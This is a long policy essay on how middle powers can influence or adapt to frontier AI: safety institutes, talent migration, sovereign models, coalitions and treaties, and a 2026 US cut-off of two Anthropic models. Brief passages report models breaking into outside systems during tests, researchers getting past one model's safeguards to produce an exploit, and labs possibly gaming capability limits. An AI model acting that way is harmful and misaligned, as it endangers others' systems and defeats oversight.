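If Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, spent as much per head on an AI safety institute as Britain does, the institute would have around £1.4 million a year. That might pay for ten specialists and very little computing. A frontier lab would probably have little reason to give them an unreleased model, because every extra tester takes up the lab's time and adds another place the model could leak from, and ten people are unlikely to find much that the hundred at Britain's institute missed.

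Singapore is the best counterexample. It has only about six million people, but its institute is recognised for multilingual testing and has a place in the network. The institute had a wealthy government and an established research centre to build on, which many small states lack.

Most very small states would do better to employ three or four people inside an existing cybersecurity agency. These staff could use Inspect to test, in the national language, the systems their government buys, and explain foreign findings to ministers. Some could spend a year at a larger institute. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise, so such sharing may become easier.

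Through a shared institute, Britain can warn a small state about a model only if it has seen the model and the lab's terms allow it to share the result. The small state can't remove this weakness by contributing more staff. In September, a country that relied on Britain for early findings about Mythos 5.1 would have had none.

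## Can talent or a frontier lab of their own change these states' position?

Many of the people who build frontier models grew up in countries without a frontier lab. Their home governments might try to use this as leverage, or to bring enough of them back to build a frontier model of their own.

### Where AI researchers train and work

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, use a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. About 17% had earned their first degrees in Europe, but only 10% worked there. American institutions employed 59%, though only 20% had earned their first degrees in the United States. By 2022, the share of such researchers working in the United States had fallen to 42%, while the share working in China had risen from 11% to 28%.

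Researchers who settle in the United States tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the sample who had studied in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions, and only three had gone anywhere else. This is discouraging for a middle power that hopes to attract such researchers.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, with a drop of 80% in the latest year, but the chart behind this claim shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall much more sharply than arrivals. If 500 people arrive and 300 leave in one year, and 300 arrive and 280 leave in a later one, net flow falls by 90% but arrivals fall by only 40%. Another chapter of Stanford HAI's report finds that both arrivals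 in the United States and departures from it have fallen.

The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks about 658,000 people outside China. If someone hasn't updated their career profile, Zeki assumes they haven't moved, so it probably misses some recent moves in both directions. This makes the latest year especially uncertain. The American net gain also didn't decline steadily. It peaked at 325 in 2022, as a 12-month average, and was down to 26 by 2025.

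BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks a much broader group of graduates, found that 12% fewer AI specialists moved between countries in 2025 than the year before. It also found that the United States lost ground as a destination for AI specialists but gained ground among other skilled workers. The United States seems to be attracting AI specialists less strongly, but the 89% figure is a poor measure of how much.

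Other countries have gained little from this so far. Stanford HAI reports net gains in 2025 of about 5 for Britain and 3 for Saudi Arabia, and a net loss of 7 for Canada, on the same scale as the American figure of 26. More researchers are staying where they are. This helps countries that already have many, such as Switzerland, which has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

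### What recruitment programmes have achieved

Since the Trump administration disrupted federal research grants in 2025, several governments have tried to hire American scientists. Slashdot's *Canada Hires 48 Scholars Away From Top US Universities* (2026) reports that Canada is recruiting 64 researchers, 48 of them from American institutions, with more than $364 million of public money. That is over $5 million each, and the programme doesn't appear to be aimed at AI in particular. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that France, Belgium and Finland are also advertising their recruits, but that the overall change can't be quantified. Not all of the scientists who moved work on AI; one who went to Finland studies how climate change affects seafood.

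Canada fell from the top three destinations for highly skilled people to seventh in 2025, according to BCG's figures. Most of the new professors will have arrived too late to be included in those figures, but a few dozen of them could hardly reverse a fall of that size.

Keeping researchers is also difficult. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left in 2023, but only about two in 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one, but this overstates its advantage in keeping staff, because a young, fast-growing company has fewer people to lose.

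### Leverage or capacity?

Talent is a poor bargaining chip because a government doesn't control it. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but the French government can't order French researchers in San Francisco to resign. Even if some left, the labs could hire replacements from almost anywhere.

A lab's local office gives the host government a little more leverage. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* argues that a lab with staff and data centres in a country has more to lose by breaking a contract to supply it. Britain is best placed to use this because it hosts DeepMind. Ministers have no formal say over the company's releases, though they may have gained something in private talks. But if a government pressed too hard, the lab could move its staff elsewhere.

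The same people are much more useful for testing, adapting and running models at home. Britain's safety institute has had real influence with about a hundred technical staff. A few dozen engineers can adapt an open-weight model to a national language or a ministry's files without a lab's permission. For this work, a programme that attracts 60 good people is a success, even though a frontier lab needs thousands.

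### What governments are building

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive frontier models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a government that could just afford the largest training run today would need about 33 times as much money to afford the largest run in four years.

The training run is also only part of the cost. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, warns that the low prices quoted for Chinese models cover only the final run. A lab also needs computing power for experiments, further training afterwards, and the AI agents that now do much of its research. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from its competitor xAI.

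Few national projects approach this scale. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts government-backed projects that put substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data for strategic reasons. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 such projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Forty percent of these countries have only one.

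Most of these projects depend on foreign companies. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all projects disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but some of those projects may have partners they haven't named.

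Disclosed investment is also concentrated. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine money already spent with planned spending that may never happen, so they are probably too high.

| Project | Announced scale |
|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion, public and private, for up to seven centres |
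| Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud | $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia processors |
| Noetra, Japan | About 27,500 Nvidia processors |
| A.X K1, a South Korean model | 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia processors for about 73 days |
| Stargate, United States | $100 billion to $500 billion by 2029 |
| Five American technology companies | Over $700 billion in 2026 alone |

The South Korean model shows how far a serious national effort is from the frontier. SK Telecom and its partners trained A.X K1 from scratch on about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model uses 33 billion parameters at a time. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is a fifth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and a fiftieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

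The Gulf projects have far more money, but they are largely American exports. Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi cloud, for example. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the Saudi and Emirati projects as among the most concrete results so far of the Trump administration's international AI strategy. Japanese and Emirati investors are also funding Stargate, which adds capacity in the United States.

### A joint lab for $500 billion

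Brookings doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change much. States could instead pool their resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could together produce competitive frontier models within a few years, but concedes that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

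Leicht has worked out what such a lab might cost. The estimate is about $500 billion over four years, made up roughly as follows:

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing power for the first months | $25 billion |
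| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that these figures are guesses, and some are inconsistent. The estimate includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated salaries of $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Chips and data centres account for far more of the total, so an error like this hardly changes it.

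The sum isn't impossible. At about $125 billion a year, it would take roughly 0.5% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the likeliest founders. If all went well, the lab might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. But Leicht expects that "none of this will happen", for several reasons:

- The United States could refuse to export the chips. The coalition could threaten to withhold lithography machines in response, but that would use up its best leverage just to keep the project alive.
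- The lab would need experienced staff from American labs, partly for the unpublished techniques they know. That source may dry up as labs share less information internally.
- American labs could deny the project their best coding agents, which would slow its research until it had built its own.
- Cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative technology that many of their voters dislike, and keep paying through several elections.

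The first obstacle may be slightly less serious than it looks, because the coalition would only be asking Washington to keep allowing sales that Nvidia wants to make. In Schelling's terms, this is deterrence, which is easier than compellence. Even so, a country that relies on American troops would find it hard to join the threat.

Leicht is ambivalent about the joint lab. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, presents it as something middle powers should build, but in the essay Leicht ends up expecting them to manage their dependence instead. Replying to the essay in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that setting the bar at $500 billion could become a case for doing nothing.

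### Attracting an existing lab

In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some Europeans suggested that the company might move to Europe. Leicht's earlier essay explains why it couldn't. Anthropic had around a million Amazon chips coming online in one American project, while Europe's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000 in total. If the company left, Washington could use export controls to cut it off from its American data centres. Anthropic also needed American investors for its planned stock market listing. That listing raised about $81 billion in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so the company is now tied even more closely to the United States.

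Leicht proposes that allied countries instead host more of the American labs' operations. These countries could offer government contracts, quick permits for data centres and laxer copyright rules for training. In return they would get some tax revenue and more secure access to models. This is much more realistic than moving a whole lab, but the United States would have to tolerate it. The host would also have little say over how the lab trains its models, and might have to give up some regulation to get the deal.

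### Would another competitor make AI more dangerous?

A joint lab might make things worse even if it succeeded. If labs cut testing short because they fear a rival will release first, another rival would give them more reason to do so. The project would also spread advanced techniques by hiring people who know them, and create another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model. A future agreement to slow down would need one more signatory, which might be reluctant to sign after spending $500 billion on catching up.

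Some points weigh against this objection. The project would start years behind, so the leading labs might not react to it at all, and any chips it bought would be unavailable to those labs. Its member governments could also set its safeguards directly, which they can't do with any frontier lab today. Leicht expects it to face less commercial pressure than American labs because governments would pay for it. But those governments would have promised their voters a frontier model, and a lab that is behind is strongly tempted to skip slow safety work. The objection therefore seems fairly strong against a project that aims for the frontier, but it hardly applies to the small models that most governments are building.

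### What a national model does buy

About two-thirds of national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS, compared with 2.8 trillion for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Smaller models can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout does, though this is a weak test because Llama Scout dates from 2025.

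Confidentiality is a common motive. Chatham House notes that under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel US-based companies to hand over data. A model that a domestic organisation runs on its own hardware avoids this risk. Abu Dhabi's cloud keeps data inside the emirate, but Oracle, a US company, operates it, so it may not give the same protection.

A state can get most of these benefits without training a model from scratch. Most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one, which costs far less. Training from scratch also lets a state control the training data, gives its engineers experience in building models, and removes its reliance on foreign companies continuing to publish theirs.

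Leicht doubts that a national model some months behind the frontier is worth a large public investment. If the United States locks away its best models and they prove decisive, a second-best model won't help, and if it doesn't lock them away, a country can import them. But this argument leaves out interruptions in access like the one in June 2026, when a good model already running at home would have kept services going until access returned. South Korea's A.X K1 could do that for some services, and so could a foreign open-weight model that the government had already downloaded.

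## Can coalitions steer AI where single states cannot?

A government acting alone has rarely changed how a frontier lab builds its models. Coalitions look more promising. In the decision model's invented example, a coalition did better by steering than by adapting, but the example assumed that the members would stay together and succeed 40% of the time. Governments have been forming coalitions on AI since 2023, so there is now some evidence about how realistic those assumptions are.

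### What members gain by pooling

Pooling chokepoints helps most when the members sell competing products. The Netherlands can't cut off the supply of DUV immersion machines by itself, because buyers could turn to Nikon in Japan, so Washington needed both governments for its January 2023 export-control deal. Pooling chokepoints at different steps of the supply chain adds less. Japan could probably stop an advanced chip factory by withholding photoresist, so it would hardly matter if Germany also withheld its mirrors. A second member also makes retaliation more awkward, since Washington would have to punish two allies at once.

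Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups whose members each make a different part, so that none can bully the others. Liu's example is optical components for AI chips, which French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies produce together. This looks like a good way to secure supplies, but it is a weaker way to put pressure on the United States, because one of the companies is American.

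States can gain leverage over AI labs by combining their markets. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce nearly 30% of world output, slightly more than the United States. If they all required the same safeguard, a lab would lose far more by leaving all their markets than by leaving only the EU's. Smaller states can also easily pool their votes at the United Nations, but a General Assembly resolution can't force a lab or a superpower to do anything.

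### Why members make separate deals

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten states press for a safeguard worth 100 to each of them, and that each state adds four percentage points to the chance of success. A state that leaves lowers the group's total expected benefit by 40 but its own by only 4, because it still gets the safeguard if the other nine succeed. It therefore gains by leaving in exchange for any deal worth more than 4, such as earlier access to new models. Washington could end a campaign with an expected benefit of 400 by offering the ten states separate deals worth a little over 40 in total.

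Each member would be harder to buy off if the campaign failed as soon as one left, because it would then lose 40 by leaving and would want at least that much in return. But Washington would have to buy off only one member, so the total price would be the same.

A coalition can keep its members by giving them benefits they would lose if they left. The EU holds together partly because no deal on AI would make up for losing access to the single market. Most AI coalitions offer their members nothing comparable.

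### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three others have followed.

| Summit | What participants agreed | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several labs accepted government testing. | Leading labs gave British and American testers early access to some models. |
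| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk. | Several companies, including Amazon and Meta, published their first frameworks. |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. | No clear change at any lab |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Labs promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. | More money for safety research, but no clear change in safeguards |

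The first two AI summits achieved the most, by asking for things that labs found easy to accept. Even so, it is uncertain how much credit the summits deserve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so the promise made there to publish one mattered mainly for companies that had not yet done so. The promise also let each company set its own limits.

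More governments attended the later summits, but they asked less of the labs. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it took on no obligations by doing so.

The New Delhi summit's most useful result for safety may have been more money for the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute runs to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Labs can use the results of this research without giving anything up. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists Canada's safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the partners. OpenAI and Microsoft added money at the summit, according to Republic World's *OpenAI,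 Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026).

### The United Nations and military AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence about non-military AI and does not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Smaller states can therefore create a body over a superpower's objection, but they can't make labs give it data, and there is no sign that the panel has affected a model's training or release. It may be more helpful to governments that lack their own experts and want an assessment from neither the US government nor a company.

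In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, such as bans on systems controlling nuclear weapons or copying themselves without human permission. Within days, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with under a month left before that deadline.

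Leicht suspects that most powerful AI decision-makers have never heard of the call. Its defenders reply that a ready text will be useful once the public starts to worry. A Chatham House (2026) study of the deadlock over AI governance partly supports them. It finds coordination nearly impossible at present and urges states and companies to work out in advance what they would propose after an AI-driven crisis. If that is right, the crisis would have to be worse than anything in 2026 so far. Disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests didn't soften Washington's opposition to international oversight.

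The talks on military AI have lost the support of both superpowers. The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) process in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its first call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

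All three texts were voluntary. The Seoul plan included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep that control. REAIM deserves little credit for this, since the United States had already made the same promise in 2022.

### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

The United States leads the coalition with the most practical influence, Pax Silica. State Department official Jacob Helberg launched it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain, among others, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The coalition aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and models, and to reduce reliance on China. Members get access to joint investments, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls.

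Brookings reports that French opposition kept the EU from joining until late June 2026. Japan and South Korea were already members by then. Italy signed separately in July, bringing the total to 25, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

That month China set up a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement. President Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight models.

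In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that no country can combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." An American official said "you can't have it both ways," according to the Jerusalem Post, which carried the story. Reuters couldn't establish whether Washington would send the letter or change it first.

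China was the obvious target, but the draft doesn't name it. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent project by American allies. It still advises allies to build their own capacity, partly inside Pax Silica and partly alongside it. It also lists ways Washington might respond, such as new conditions on chip exports and tighter terms in cloud contracts. These possible responses are a reason to doubt the decision model's assumption that a coalition would suffer no more retaliation than a lone state.

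Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both organisations. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because it had to wait for an American export licence. China supplies other parts of its AI systems, and the United States wants its minerals. Kazakhstan still belonged to both organisations in October, so a state that both superpowers want can apparently ignore the pressure to choose, at least for a while.

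Pax Silica combines many of the chokepoints that a middle-power alliance would need, including Dutch lithography, Japanese materials and South Korean memory, but it uses them mainly against China. Its published aims give members no say in how American labs train their models. It could also make another alliance harder to form, since its members now have investments and good relations with Washington to lose.

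### Canada and Britain try to lead

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that middle powers would be "on the menu" if they weren't at the table. Hague (2026) takes up Carney's advice to build coalitions issue by issue, with whichever partners share enough common ground. Canada had already formed a technology partnership with Australia and India, and in February it began another with Germany. Both focus mainly on developing and supplying technology, which is closer to adaptation than to steering.

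Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private companies already hold the influential positions, and notes that Nvidia is worth almost as much as Germany produces in a year. The comparison is misleading because it sets a company's total value against one year of a country's output. But the objection is fair for AI, because even if every middle power agreed on a safeguard, they would still need something the labs want to get the labs to adopt it.

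Britain has the most ambitious plan. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to act as an honest broker for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. Burnham now hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, governments would agree on four aims:

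- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Pagoulatos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, compares the plan with Gordon Brown's effort to unite the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the crisis was already costing the largest economies a great deal, whereas the United States and China still expect to gain from advanced AI.

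Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that Washington has said it will press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Because the G20 works by consensus, one determined member can block a compact or strip it of substance. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports British leadership but warns that it needs both the United States and China on board.

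Britain plans to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could be a mistake, because Parliament can pass a law without US agreement, and a working British law would give other governments a model to copy.

A smaller alternative is for middle powers to cooperate without waiting for the superpowers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more of them see the need for this and urges Britain to help. The EU would be an essential partner because the others could copy its rules on testing frontier models. If Britain, Canada and Japan did so, Washington would have to pressure all three as well as the EU.

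### A plan to halt superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost everything, and doesn't assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first.

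The argument begins with a race between the superpowers. The authors expect it to end in one of three ways: one country gains permanent dominance, a country that is losing starts a war, or humans lose control of AI. A middle power could lose its independence or be destroyed in any of these, and it can neither win the race nor stop it alone. The paper therefore proposes a treaty, which would work roughly as follows:

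1. Members give up building superintelligence themselves and accept inspections.
2. They restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the treaty, put heavy tariffs on those countries' AI services, and share the revenue.
3. As more countries join, staying outside becomes more expensive, until even a superpower would rather join.
4. If a country still tries to build superintelligence, members treat this as a threat to their survival.

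Leicht reads the last step as including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the paper is honest about what a halt would require, but calls the plan "an outright impossible sell" because it offers no way to back out and gives each member a strong reason to defect.

The shared revenue is meant to reduce that temptation and would help a little. But it depends on members continuing to buy AI from the countries they are trying to stop, and those countries could refuse to sell. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also have to give up some of their most valuable exports, so they would lose the most by staying and could expect the best offers to leave.

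The paper gives a better answer, which is that no separate deal is worth much to a country that superintelligence then destroys. In the earlier arithmetic, if success is worth 10,000 to each member instead of 100, the price of buying one off rises from 4 to 400. So the coalition might hold if its governments were convinced that the danger was that large, but at present they aren't. Even the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, one of the strongest official warnings so far, stressed how uncertain the risk was.

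### Two treaties that smaller states began

Ireland had no nuclear weapons in 1958, when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first asked the UN General Assembly to stop them from spreading. Many countries abstained, and Aiken withdrew the proposal. Ireland kept proposing new versions, and in 1961 the Assembly adopted one unanimously. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties in 1967, and Aiken was the first to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened for signature the next year.

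Ireland succeeded without any leverage because both superpowers came to want what it proposed. China's first nuclear test in 1964 had made them more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. This precedent is only partly encouraging for a middle power that wants to restrain the labs. The closest equivalent would be an agreement to keep dangerous AI away from everyone except the United States and China. Such an agreement might make the world safer, but it would mostly bind the middle powers that drafted it.

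In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban on landmines within about a year, with or without the major powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost ended.

The landmine ban could do a lot without the superpowers because its members owned and used landmines themselves. Middle powers have no frontier models to destroy, so they would have to rely on stigma. Stigma also discouraged some use of mines outside the treaty, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of satisfied users is much harder to stigmatise. Even the landmine ban weakened when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it around the start of 2026 because they feared Russia.

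### Host, drafter and verifier

Some roles require only that the superpowers find a smaller state useful, and the easiest of these is hosting talks. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on research priorities for AI safety. Astralis Foundation counts this among the ways middle powers have already made AI safer, but there is no clear evidence that the meeting changed any lab's decisions.

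The superpowers may not need a host, however. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed directly on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Meetings at the highest level also do not guarantee results. Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November.

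Drafting standards is more promising, partly because it avoids the American objection to new oversight bodies. A standard for testing models needs no new institution, and a lab can adopt it without accepting a foreign government's authority.

Verification would matter most if the superpowers wanted to limit AI, since neither would take the other's word. Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists, including Americans and Soviets, to study how countries could work together to detect underground explosions. The group spent two decades working out how to share and analyse seismic data, and the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was built on that work. The treaty still isn't in force, but the system is running and has detected North Korea's tests.

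Middle powers could start similar work on AI now. Inspectors would need to check how many chips a data centre is using, and whether it is training a new model, without seeing the company's code. Governments could test ways of doing this in their own data centres without a lab's permission. Astralis is offering about $10 million for projects on middle powers and AI, and one of the themes is helping the great powers coordinate. A single rich government could easily spend more.

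OpenAI's leaders may have created a use for such work. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely pieces of text.

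In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan offers to collaborate but criticises the measure. He argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful results, and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text.

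These problems strengthen the case for outside testers. Labs usually want their models to score well, but under a limit they would have a reason to make a powerful model look weak. Someone without a stake in the result would have to test what the model can do and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Britain's institute already has the skills for much of this, and Singapore might be more acceptable to Chinese labs. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, so the European Commission could help by saying in advance which safety agreements it would allow.

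The opportunity is still limited. Altman and Brockman have made a proposal to other labs but no commitment, and the labs could choose American testers or check one another. Washington could also ask the labs again to withhold new models from Britain's testers, as it did in September. But a smaller state could supply what the labs are asking for without threatening anybody, and if a government waits for the labs to reach an agreement, they will probably have already chosen who will check the agreement.

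## How can a state prepare for losing access to foreign models?

Belonging to an American-led coalition doesn't secure a country's access to American AI. Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica, but in June 2026 they lost access to Anthropic's two newest models within hours, at the same time as everyone else. A government can't rule out another such loss, but it can make one much less harmful for far less than the cost of its own frontier model.

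### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

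On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not include details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

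The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document that raised the alarm as misleading.

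Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Foreign defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5, since on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its international partners' access with the government.

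OpenAI faced limits at almost the same time. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed to this at the government's request but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having approved the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

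### What the withdrawal proved

The US government can take a frontier model off the world market in an evening. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using the affected models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the US order applied to the developer, not the platform.

It's less certain that American law allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill now in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended so soon that a court may never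 settle the question.

Christakis argues convincingly that US officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, Americans included, so the episode also doesn't show that Washington meant to cut off its allies. Export control was the fastest legal tool officials had, and it works by restricting foreigners. This explanation is only slightly reassuring for an ally, because it means a friendly country can lose a model through a dispute it has no part in.

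The loss of access to Fable 5 in June was a mild test of how well countries would cope. The model had been on sale for three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and users could go back to older models from the same company.

### Contracts and guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough cost ranges for several preparations. The table adds two others that mainly take staff time.

| Preparation | Indicative cost | Main weakness |
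|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and government guarantees | Lawyers' and diplomats' time | Washington can override them |
| A second supplier | Extra integration and testing | Both suppliers may answer to one government |
| An open-weight model adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model | It falls behind during a long cut-off |
| Domestic inference capacity | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | It needs imported chips |
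| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Such people are scarce |

A company can't promise to disobey its own government, so an ordinary supply contract gives little protection against an order like the one in June. The contract can still require the supplier to give notice where the law allows, keep older versions running and help customers move their work elsewhere.

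Only the government that might order a cutoff can offer stronger protection. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other states to ask the US government to publish its criteria for restricting access, consult them before any restriction, exempt allies and provide some remedy if access ends. Chatham House recommends agreements that specify when either side may suspend them.

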